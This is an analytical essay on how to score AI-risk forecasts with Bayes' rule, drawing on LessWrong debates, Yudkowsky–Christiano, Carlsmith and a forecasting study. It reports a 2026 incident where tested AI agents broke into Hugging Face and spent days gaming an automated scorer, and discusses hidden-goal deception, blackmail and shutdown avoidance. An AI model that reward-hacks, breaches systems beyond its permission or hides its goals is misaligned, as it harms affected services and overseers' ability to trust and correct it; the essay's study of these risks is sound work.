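In the same discussion as Turner's complaint, a participant asked when training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly, would break down. The participant said that "at superintelligence" would be a disappointing answer. The respondent who had denied being surprised by GPT-4 was unsure of the exact point, but expected the method to fail in opaque systems that were highly agentic and highly situationally aware. Such systems pursue goals over many steps by themselves, and they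 know what they are and when someone is testing them. GPT-4 was opaque but not very agentic. The respondent added that the failures would not look like a broom flooding a room, because a system that capable would not be stupid.

This prediction is more specific than most verbal ones. It names conditions that GPT-4 did not meet and later systems might, and it excludes one type of failure. But it gives no probability or date, and it does not specify what a failing system would be trying to achieve.

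By 2026, AI companies had systems much closer to the description. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across all major AI companies. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research then examined the July case in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

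OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, wrote in his summary that the agents quickly found a way to cheat and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. For choosing between views of AI risk, stealing answers and studying the scorer can count as one outcome, since both are ways of getting a good score, while a drive for lasting power would have been a different outcome.

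We can split the 2023 prediction into two versions. In one, training fails because agents learn to pursue high scores by any means. In the other, it fails because they acquire long-term goals that power would help them achieve. On the rival view, training mostly works and companies can patch the remaining faults. The probabilities below are again illustrative. An "incident" means a serious unauthorised action by agents at a leading AI company by the end of 2026.

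| View | Incident | Score was the motive, given an incident | Both | Bits relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mostly works | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Training fails through score-seeking | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | +1.4 |
| Training fails through power-seeking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.8 |

The incident alone favours both versions of the prediction over the rival by 1.4 bits. Adding the motive leaves the score-seeking version's lead unchanged but puts the power-seeking version behind the rival. The respondent didn't choose between the two versions, so the fairest way to score the original prediction is to average the probabilities they assign to the evidence. With equal weights, the average is 0.44, which puts the original prediction about 0.7 bits ahead of the rival.

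One reason to give the rival a probability as high as 0.3 is a forecast that Barnett and colleagues published in November 2025. They named sycophancy and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already showed both. Agents that cheat a scorer are reward hacking, so the optimists did forecast the type of failure that occurred. They did not forecast its scale, and they too gave no number.

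Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the findings "exactly what has been predicted". Even a forecaster who had been certain of an incident of this kind would gain at most 3.7 to 1, or 1.9 bits, on a rival who gave it a probability of 0.27. To claim more, Mowshowitz would have to show that the optimists had given it a much lower probability. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Her figure can't be used in Bayes' rule because it describes how close the incident seemed to a takeover, not a probability.

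### How far to trust the motive

The power-seeking version lost bits because of the investigators' conclusions about motive, which could be wrong. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. Mother Jones quotes them admitting they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

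Strictly, then, the evidence is that the investigators reported a score-related motive. Suppose they would have reported one 30% of the time even if the agents had wanted power. The power-seeking version's combined probability then rises from 0.16 to 0.35, while its rival's rises only from 0.27 to 0.28, so the power-seeking version goes from losing 0.8 bits against its rival to gaining 0.3. The result is very sensitive to this error rate, which nobody has measured. If a pessimist assumes that agents can nearly always hide their motives, such reports become worthless as evidence for or against power-seeking, and the pessimist could not cite a later report of innocent-looking records from power-seeking agents as support either.

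About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages took part in the attack, but they were influencing one another, so their participation is closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. The LessWrong discussion of the report describes one agent that refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Its refusal shows that the training did not fail in the same way every time.

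How the agents were trained also matters, because the 2023 prediction was about human feedback. AI companies also train agents on tasks that a program scores, and this may be what taught them to focus so much on scorers. If so, the same incident could have happened regardless of how well human feedback works. It would then be equally probable under the prediction and its rival, and would provide zero bits of evidence for either.

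Dozens of incidents are already on record, so asking whether there will be at least one more in 2027 is no longer useful. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. If the logs also recorded how much work agents did without incident, pessimists and optimists could each write down in advance how often they expect agents to overreach in 2027, and how often they expect them to do so for something other than a score.

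## What if a view says nothing about the years before very powerful AI?

Some pessimists expect AI to be useful and mostly well behaved until it is strong enough to take over. Their theory of catastrophe gives no probabilities for how often AI will misbehave before then, so they would have nothing to write down for 2027, for example. People argued on LessWrong in 2023 about whether such a view incurs the Occam penalty, as a diffuse view does.

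### "Until it explodes"

This was the argument in which Alex Turner complained that GPT-4 should have been hard to make helpful. His opponent had written that he expected AI to look "pretty great until it explodes". Turner answered that if someone's hypothesis spreads its probability over a wider range of outcomes than his own, and he can predict events more sharply, those events shift the odds towards his theory. He summed up the opposing view as "Anything can happen before the explosion", and said that such a noncommittal theory should be dropped once a rival makes better-concentrated claims about both present and future AI.

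His opponent replied that their two models would probably make the same short-term predictions and so score equally. The evidence that distinguishes them would come later, at a time when he thinks there is a decent chance that everyone is dead. He accepted that if people are still alive in 20 or 30 years, this will count against him, but he had not put much probability on being dead already. If he had given that 5%, survival up to 2023 would have lowered his score by 0.07 bits relative to an optimist who gave it zero. If he also gives survival over the next 30 years 40% and the optimist gives it 95%, surviving that long would lower his relative score by a further 1.2 bits.

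Another commenter thought Turner was wrong to count poor forecasts about the world before AGI against the theory, because worries about alignment mostly concern the world after AGI. The commenter gave the example of someone with a good theory of Go, who shouldn't lose confidence in it because he misjudges a chess move. By the same reasoning, the commenter said, good forecasts about current AI shouldn't count in the theory's favour either, so it can be judged only by the quality of its arguments.

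This position is consistent, but few pessimists keep to it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of chatbot misbehaviour that they say their theory predicts. A pessimist can't count today's systems as evidence when they attempt blackmail but dismiss them as irrelevant when they are friendly. Comparing today's AI and very powerful AI to chess and Go also assumes that the two are separate, whereas Turner gave at least a 50% chance that transformative AI will be a natural outgrowth of language models with extra software around them.

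Another commenter pointed out that Turner had misquoted his opponent. "I expect AI to look pretty great" is a forecast, and it rules out many possible outcomes. The commenter suggested that it might come from a different model than the one about catastrophe, in which case we can score the forecast without scoring that model. The forecast is hard to score, because Turner's opponent gave no probability and "great" could refer to usefulness or to good behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against it only if "great" refers to good behaviour.

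### Filling in the silence

If a view gives no probabilities for what happens before very powerful AI, someone has to supply them to score it against a rival, and the result depends almost entirely on how they choose them.

Suppose five questions about AI come due before any catastrophe could happen. Each has eight possible answers, and a rival gave a probability of 0.5 to each answer that turned out to be correct. (Each probability takes account of the earlier answers, so we can multiply them.)

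| How someone fills the silence | Probability for each correct answer | Result against the rival | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the eight answers | 0.125 | Loses by 1,024 to 1 | 10 |
| With forecasts from an informed observer | 0.4 | Loses by about 3 to 1 | 1.6 |
| With the rival's own forecasts | 0.5 | Even | 0 |

The theory of catastrophe and the evidence are the same in every row. Turner's argument is very strong in the top row, but that row treats all eight answers as equally likely, which almost nobody who follows AI believes, whatever they think about doom. A critic who assigns those equal probabilities to the pessimist is attributing a belief he doesn't hold, much like a critic who widens someone else's prior to 1,000 minutes. It is fairer to ask what a well-informed person would forecast if they accepted the theory of catastrophe and also knew the ordinary facts about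 AI. If that person gave each correct answer 0.6, the view that supposedly makes no predictions about these years would beat the rival by 2.5 to 1, though the theory of catastrophe would have contributed nothing to that result.

Even a loss of 3 to 1 lowers the probability of catastrophe less than one might think. Suppose an onlooker gives the theory of doom 50%, the sharp rival 10% and various other optimistic views 40%, and every view except the rival assigned each correct answer a probability of 0.4. After the five answers, the rival rises to 25% and the theory of doom falls only to 41%, because some of the rival's gain comes from the other optimistic views.

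### The price of borrowing

The pessimist can avoid falling behind by adopting his rival's forecasts, as in the bottom row. He has to adopt them on every question and before the results are known. If he waits to see which forecasts succeed, he is only narrowing his prior after the fact. Even if he adopts them in advance, doing so has a drawback, which philosophers of science discuss as the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

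Suppose a weather model predicts rain tomorrow, and it rains. The claim "this weather model is right and there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa" predicted the rain equally well. Under Bayesian inference, the rain therefore makes the combined claim more probable, but only because it makes the first half more probable. Rain has nothing to do with Europa, so the probability of life there stays the same.

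Suppose we replace the weather model with a borrowed forecast. Let $M$ be a near-term model of AI progress and $D$ the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. An onlooker initially gives $M$ a probability of 20% and $D$ a probability of 30%, and thinks the two are independent. Then results arrive that are 16 times as likely if $M$ is true as if it is false.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
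| $M$ | 20% | 80% |
| $M$ and $D$ | 6% | 24% |
| $M$ and not $D$ | 14% | 56% |
| $D$ | 30% | 30% |

The whole view of a pessimist who borrowed $M$ is now four times as probable, but so is that of an optimist who believes $M$ and expects no catastrophe. The Bayes factor between them is 1, as it was for the pair who both expected agents to do a week's programming by the end of 2027. If the results had gone against $M$, the pessimist's whole view would have become less probable, but the probability of his claim of doom would not have changed in that case either.

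If $D$ depends on $M$, the borrowed success is evidence about $D$. Suppose $M$ is a model on which AI progress is very fast, and the onlooker thinks that catastrophe has a 30% chance if $M$ is right and only 5% if it is wrong, because slower progress leaves more time for safety work. The same results then raise the onlooker's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 25%. They give the pessimist some support, but only for an onlooker who already accepted the 30% and 5% figures, which the results do not test. Someone who thinks fast progress makes catastrophe less likely would lower their probability of catastrophe after seeing the same results.

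### One model for the present and the future

Turner rejected his opponent's claim that the two of them would make the same forecasts. He said his model of AGI risk grew out of the one he used in ordinary AI research, which made detailed predictions, and that his beliefs about the difficulty of alignment changed from week to week as results came in. Because the same model covered present and future AI, he thought he could keep gaining evidence for it whether or not his opponents predicted anything.

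Turner gave several examples besides GPT-4. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit written principles. The developers train it on the rewritten answers, and then on an AI's judgements of which of two answers fits the principles better. Turner argued that people who thought it was very hard for an AI to reason about itself should have expected this to go badly, but it worked well. He and his students also studied a neural network trained to solve many different mazes. People who thought training favours a single simple goal should have expected the network to contain one unified representation of the goal, but Turner and his students found several redundant ones.

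In both cases Turner was deciding what his opponents' theory implied, as he had with GPT-4. His example of steering vectors is better evidence. A steering vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to change the model's behavior, for example to make it flatter people less. Turner regarded such results as evidence against the idea that intelligence is a "package deal", in which nobody can remove the dangerous parts without losing the useful ones. He says he had predicted the results in a conversation with his opponent, who had expected the opposite. So the two men did disagree about something before any explosion, although Turner mentions no probabilities that could be used to score their predictions.

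Whether such successes support his view of the future depends on a further assumption. Let $N$ be the claim that his model is right about today's systems, and $F$ the claim that it is also right about very powerful ones. If the evidence $E$ bears on $F$ only through $N$, then

$$\Pr(F \mid E) = \Pr(F \mid N)\Pr(N \mid E) + \Pr(F \mid \text{not } N)\Pr(\text{not } N \mid E)$$

Suppose two people each start with 50% on $N$, and results favouring $N$ by 9 to 1 raise this to 90%. Both give $F$ a 10% chance if $N$ is false. The first expects today's regularities to last and gives $F$ an 80% chance if $N$ is true, so the results raise her probability of $F$ from 45% to 73%. The second expects powerful systems to be very different and gives $F$ only a 15% chance if $N$ is true, so his probability of $F$ rises from 12.5% to 14.5%. Measured in log-odds, the results shift both people by 3.2 bits on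 $N$, which concerns today's systems, but on $F$ they shift her by 1.7 bits and him by only about 0.25.

So Turner is right that today's evidence for a single model can also support its later predictions, but he still faces the problem of irrelevant conjunction. "My model holds now and will keep holding" and "my model holds now and will then break down" fit today's results equally well. The reason to favour the first is the prior judgement that such a breakdown is unlikely.

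Turner defended that judgement against pessimists who say that powerful systems will develop coherent goals of their own under training conditions that present systems don't meet. He argued that anyone who understands the biases of training well enough to describe unknown future systems should also be able to make good predictions about modern ones. This is a reasonable demand on a theory about how training works, but it has less force against a claim about what an AI would do once it could defeat any human attempt to stop it, because no current system has been in that situation. Similarly, an engineer can know that a dam will fail if water flows over the top without being able to predict how much it leaks in normal conditions.

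### Two people extrapolating straight lines

Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into the same difficulty in 2021, in the debate that led to their Olympiad bet. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes their disagreement about takeoff, the transition from today's AI to systems that transform the world. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, and predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass some threshold and become overwhelmingly powerful soon afterwards. He compared this to the step from chimpanzees to humans, and to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker version a year earlier. He also doubted that economic statistics would give any warning, since regulators could keep useful AI off the market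 and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that the best way forward was to make testable predictions about the next five years, but they had great trouble finding any on which they differed. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* says the two worlds "look the same until you are dead". Both men were inclined to forecast the near future by extending straight lines on graphs.

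In a September 2021 conversation, whose transcript Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from earlier technologies. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any short-term predictions about AI being different, and wished for one that could be checked before the end of the world. Elsewhere he complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events such as the Go program AlphaGo's victory had caught gradualists out. If the two sides' forecasts really were the same, Christiano wrote, then in five years Yudkowsky shouldn't say "and see how much the world looked like I said?"

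Past events could not replace new forecasts. Christiano and colleagues discussed how surprising the Go programs had been. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then changed this to about ten after rechecking the ratings. Yudkowsky worried that someone could choose a measure in hindsight that made progress look smooth. Neither man had recorded a forecast beforehand, so they could not score how surprising the programs had been.

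Two forecasters who expect the same trend can still be tested against each other if they disagree about how often trends break. Christiano said he gave lower probabilities to sudden jumps than Yudkowsky did, and proposed counting how many of ten quantities have a year with four times more change than in any previous year. Suppose he had given each quantity a 5% chance of such a jump, Yudkowsky had given each 10%, and the ten were independent. The result would favor Christiano by 0.8 bits if none of them jumped, and Yudkowsky by 1.4 bits if two did. The Bayes factor for the whole set would not have been 1, even though both men's best guess on most of the questions would have been that the trend continues.

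They also came close to a disagreement about romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned a billion dollars a year before self-driving cars earned ten billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach a billion before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads, though he thought existing self-driving technology might earn ten billion in some less regulated niche. Neither gave a probability. Yudkowsky said they were still only drawing images of the future, but he thought that was much better than having none.

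Even a long record of such forecasts would mostly have tested their views about the speed of takeoff. Christiano thinks the risk from misaligned AI is almost unrelated to speed, except that preparing in advance is more useful if takeoff is fast (Christiano and colleagues). If he had won every bet, an onlooker who agreed with him about this should have become more confident of gradual progress but hardly less worried about catastrophe.

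### Does everyday evidence leave the odds unchanged?

An essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026 extends this difficulty to unprecedented catastrophes in general. It argues that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power and perfect logic could not settle the probability of such a catastrophe using data from before it. Another year without disaster fits a model that ends in doom about as well as one that ends happily, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the prior determines the answer. The essay calls this evidential screening.

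The prior in turn depends on what the author calls a framework and compares to a programming language. In algorithmic information theory, a hypothesis gets a higher prior probability if a shorter program can express it. A story of deceptive AI might be short in a language built from Yudkowsky's concepts and long in one built from those of Nick Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The disagreement is limited by the length of the program needed to translate between the languages. If that program takes 10 bits, the prior probabilities that the two languages give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 1,024. This gap can persist indefinitely if the evidence never supplies anything like 10 bits.

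A commenter objected with a story about aliens whose planet no meteor has ever hit. The aliens use telescopes and see a moon-sized meteor heading towards them. They can work out from physics what the impact would do, so nobody would call their chance of extinction unknowable. The commenter argued that people who disagree about AI doom also appeal to models, in their case of algorithms, economics and politics, and that others can check those models against the world today.

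The author answered that the aliens agree on the mechanism and need only measure the meteor, while people arguing about AI disagree about the mechanism. One hypothesis might say that AI systems will deceive their makers and cause a catastrophe, and another that institutions will keep AI safe. If both predict everything observed so far equally well, those observations cannot favor either one.

This is true, but only because it assumes that the two hypotheses make identical predictions. The author concedes that real frameworks predict some things with different accuracy, but replies that successful models are modular, so each side can borrow the better near-term forecasts and end up with a combined model that fits the record. If a pessimist does this, present evidence no longer counts for or against his claim of doom. The argument therefore holds for people who borrow forecasts, but it doesn't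 show that everyone must do so. Someone who had stated a probability for the steering-vector results in advance would have gained or lost bits on them.

Many likelihood ratios close to 1 can combine into strong evidence. If each of fifty independent observations favours one model by only 1.1 to 1, together they favour it by about 117 to 1. The author maintains that the combined evidence also stays weak, but that is a claim about what AI systems and institutions will do, which no theorem about programming languages can establish.

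The author also argues that the same observation can move two frameworks' estimates in opposite directions, so that the gap between them wanders instead of closing. For example, a new model that finds many unknown security flaws might raise the probability of doom in one framework and lower it in the other. This argument doesn't fit well with evidential screening, because evidence that was fully screened off from the catastrophe would move neither estimate. And once the estimates have moved apart, the frameworks may make different predictions about what happens next, so later events can favour one over the other. The gap keeps wandering only for people who never compare how well the frameworks have predicted events.

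People in the 2023 argument on LessWrong read the same evidence in opposite ways. One participant took the success of training on human feedback as good news about alignment. Another suggested that it might be bad news, because companies would have no reason to develop methods that keep working on much more capable systems. The second commenter thought it might be better if the simple method failed obviously while AI was still too weak to be dangerous.

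The meteor objection succeeds in part. Researchers can study deception and institutional safeguards now, as METR's investigators did when they looked for the motive behind the Hugging Face break-in. But the aliens can also rely on gravity working the same way for small and large bodies, and people have no comparable assurance about AI systems of very different abilities. With each more capable generation of models, researchers can check whether a regularity found in the last one still holds, and the result is evidence about the assumption Turner needed.

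The essay reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that people with different frameworks agree on precursors, meaning earlier events that both accept would make catastrophe more or less likely. The 2023 participants had already found one. The respondent who expected human feedback to fail in highly agentic systems agreed that if it kept working up to an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, "we'd probably be fine". The participant who had raised the question explained that this matters because, if the method fails only above the human range, people could first build trustworthy AIs of human ability and then use them to help align slightly smarter ones. Neither said how likely the method was to work up to that level.

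## Does evidence move opinion within a camp or between camps?

Pessimists disagree with one another about how AI would cause a catastrophe, and optimists disagree about why it won't. An event that someone cites in support of "the case for AI risk" may have been likely on one pessimist's account and unlikely on the others. To score a whole camp $C$, we can treat it as a weighted mixture of sub-models $S_1, S_2, \dots$, each of them one specific version of the camp's view. If $w_i$ is the probability that $S_i$ is the correct version, given that the camp is right, then

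$$\Pr(E \mid C) = \sum_i w_i \Pr(E \mid S_i)$$

This is the camp's marginal likelihood. The weights are degrees of belief, so a mechanism doesn't get a higher weight just because more people write about it.

### Four kinds of pessimist and three kinds of optimist

Suppose an onlooker thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right. The question is whether AI agents at leading companies will take more unauthorised actions to raise their scores next year than this year. The numbers below are invented.

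| Sub-model | Weight in its camp | Probability of an increase | Weight after an increase | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: agents chase scores until nobody can control them | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Pessimist: agents with hidden goals behave well until they can win | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 90% |
| Pessimist: competing companies hand control to obedient agents | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 70% |
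| Pessimist: people use obedient agents as weapons | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Optimist: agents misbehave for a while and companies fix the faults | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 6% |
| Optimist: AI spreads slowly, as earlier technologies did | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Optimist: training already conveys human goals well | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1% |

The weighted average probability of the increase is 0.30 for the pessimists and 0.31 for the optimists. If the increase happens, the Bayes factor is 0.97, or about a twentieth of a bit in the optimists' favour. Within the pessimists' camp, the probability of the score-chasing account rises from 25% to 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.30, or 67%. Pessimists would have good reason to change what they worry about, but the onlooker would have learned almost nothing about which camp is right.

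A pessimist who had argued for the score-chasing account could truthfully say that she gave the increase a probability of 0.8. If the whole camp takes credit for her forecast, it claims a likelihood of 0.8 instead of 0.30, which overstates its evidence by 1.4 bits and makes the increase seem to favour pessimists over optimists by 2.6 to 1. Critics can make the opposite error by quoting only the pessimist who worries about weapons, whose probability of 0.1 understates the camp's likelihood by 1.6 bits.

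The first error is limited in size. A camp's likelihood is at least any one member's likelihood times that member's starting weight, so a sub-model with a starting weight of 0.25 can outscore its camp by at most 4 to 1, or two bits, however long the record. If the score-chasing account keeps forecasting well, it gains most of the camp's weight, and the camp's forecasts become nearly the same as that account's.

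### Changing the mechanism after the evidence

Bayes' rule requires a camp to change its favoured mechanism when the evidence favours another sub-model. Critics often treat this change as an evasion, but it isn't one if the camp's score still includes the weight it had put on the old sub-model.

Suppose the pessimists had put 70% on hidden goals and 10% on each of the other three accounts. Their likelihood for an increase would then be 0.24, so an increase would favour the optimists by about 1.3 to 1. After the increase, hidden goals would still be the pessimists' leading account at 58%, with score-chasing at 33%. If there were another increase the following year, and each account gave it the same probability as before, score-chasing would become the leading account at 68% and hidden goals would fall to 30%.

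The pessimists gave the two years of evidence a probability of 0.094, and the optimists gave it 0.109. This puts the pessimists 0.2 bits behind, even though score-chasing, the account they now favour, predicted both years well. If they now say they had always meant score-chasing, they are claiming a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would put them 2.6 bits ahead. The 2.8-bit difference comes entirely from ignoring the weight they first gave to their other accounts.

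The result depends on these weights, which few people publish. If the onlooker had instead given score-chasing 40% of the pessimists' weight and each of the others 20%, the camp's likelihood would have been 0.40, and the first increase would have favoured pessimists by 1.3 to 1. An onlooker has to choose the weights, like the width of a prior, before seeing the evidence.

### The chance of catastrophe can still move

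The overall probability of catastrophe can change even when the odds between the camps hardly do, because the sub-models imply different chances of catastrophe. With the table's figures, the average chance is 65% among the pessimists' accounts and about 4% among the optimists'. At even odds between the camps, the onlooker's overall probability is 34%. After an increase in score-chasing, the pessimists' average falls to 52.5% and the overall probability to 28%.

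So more misbehaviour would make this onlooker less worried, because it shifts probability from hidden goals, which she considers the most dangerous possibility, to a fault that people can see and work on. Someone who swapped the 40% and the 90% would also start at 34% but end at 40%. The two could agree on every likelihood in the table and still draw opposite conclusions from the same news.

### Why nobody can expect to become more worried on average

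If there is no increase, the first onlooker's probability of catastrophe rises to 37%. She had given an increase a probability of 0.305, so her average future estimate is

$$0.305 \times 28.1\% + 0.695 \times 37.2\% \approx 34.4\%$$

which is her present estimate. This holds for any evidence $E$ and any claim $D$, because the cases in which $D$ is true divide into those where $E$ occurs and those where it doesn't:

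$$\Pr(D) = \Pr(D \mid E)\Pr(E) + \Pr(D \mid \text{not } E)\Pr(\text{not } E)$$

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to a pattern he had noticed in himself and others, who became much more worried when a new AI model came out even though it was about as good as they had expected. He gave the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, will be "scary smart". She puts the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall probability of doom should already be 42%. But while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, she might put the first figure at only 20%, which gives 18% overall, and jump to 50% only when she sees a scary smart GPT-6 for herself.

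Her numbers would also let someone take money from her. She would agree now to sell a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case. But if GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she would value the ticket at $50. This difference shows that her present figure is wrong only if she trusts her later reaction. Carlsmith accepts, for example, that a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise his estimate of a crash today just because he knows he will panic on board.

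The rule allows people to predict which way their estimates will probably move. Carlsmith describes people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. They should be 80% sure that they will see no sign and that their estimate will rise to 10%, but this is balanced by a 20% chance that it will drop to zero. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely, and that it carries a small risk which nobody can rule out in advance, can expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI approaches. But AGI arriving as expected would not explain a rise to 50%.

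Carlsmith also derives a limit on how likely large increases are. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 1% and thinks there is a probability $q$ that he will one day put it at 10% or more. Those cases contribute at least $q \times 10\%$ to his average future estimate, which has to equal 1%, so $q$ can be at most 10%. In general, the chance that a probability will grow by a factor of $x$ is at most $1/x$. The same limit means that someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.99% has to be at least 99% sure that he will never drop to 99%.

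In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried person say, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." This position is incoherent under the rule.

His estimates broke the limit, or came close to it. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such AI arrived. He soon realised that its arrival would frighten him more than that, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his earlier figures, an increase that large should have been less than 50% likely. He doubted that new evidence explained the change, and thought it better to admit the mistake than to stay consistent with a bad number.

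### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would bring the camps closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The team found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

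Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

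| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave as a reason that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the camps, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

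The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely they would think catastrophe was if it did. The researchers then paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much learning the answer could be expected to reduce the disagreement within each pair. The table gives the result for the median pair on six of the questions.

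| Event by 2030 | Probability, concerned | Probability, sceptics | Share of disagreement closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% |
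| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 1.6% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation for the METR question with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

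Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into about 22%. With this weighting, the average future gap is roughly one point smaller than the present gap. Using a measure with a logarithmic scale, the researchers put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

The rule about expected belief explains most of this. By her own probabilities, Yael's average future estimate is still 22.9%. That average falls only when someone weights the two results by the combined 22%, which makes the reassuring result more likely than she thinks it is. If she and Blake had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap in percentage points would have stayed the same. A crux can therefore be highly relevant to both people and still not bring them closer on average, unless they disagree about how likely it is.

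By the same arithmetic, a question can push people apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put catastrophe at 30% and thought there was a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put catastrophe at one in a billion, thought there was a 1% chance of the researchers halving their estimates and would not change her own either way. Combining the two forecasts gives about a 5% chance of the halving, so Riley's expected estimate is about 33%, further from Claire's than before.

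The limit that Carlsmith derived also applies to the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. The median sceptic would have moved tenfold, to 1%, if METR had found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. A small expected change is therefore not a sign of stubbornness. The 5% figure also doesn't limit how far the evidence up to 2030 could move opinion, since the participants gave no forecasts for several surprises happening together.

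### Disagreement inside each group

The concerned participants disagreed about what the METR finding would mean, which the medians don't show. One would have added ten points to his estimate because dangerous AI would be closer than he had thought. Another would have been slightly less worried, because evaluators good enough to reveal such abilities by 2030 would be a hopeful sign. A third thought the two effects might cancel out. This is what we'd expect if members of a camp put different weights on its sub-models. The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, but for many others it made no difference, and a few pairs would have ended up further apart.

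The two groups' views also overlapped over a longer period. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thus thought AI was dangerous but would be slow to become so. Evidence of faster progress could lead them to raise their estimates for this century without accepting any new mechanism.

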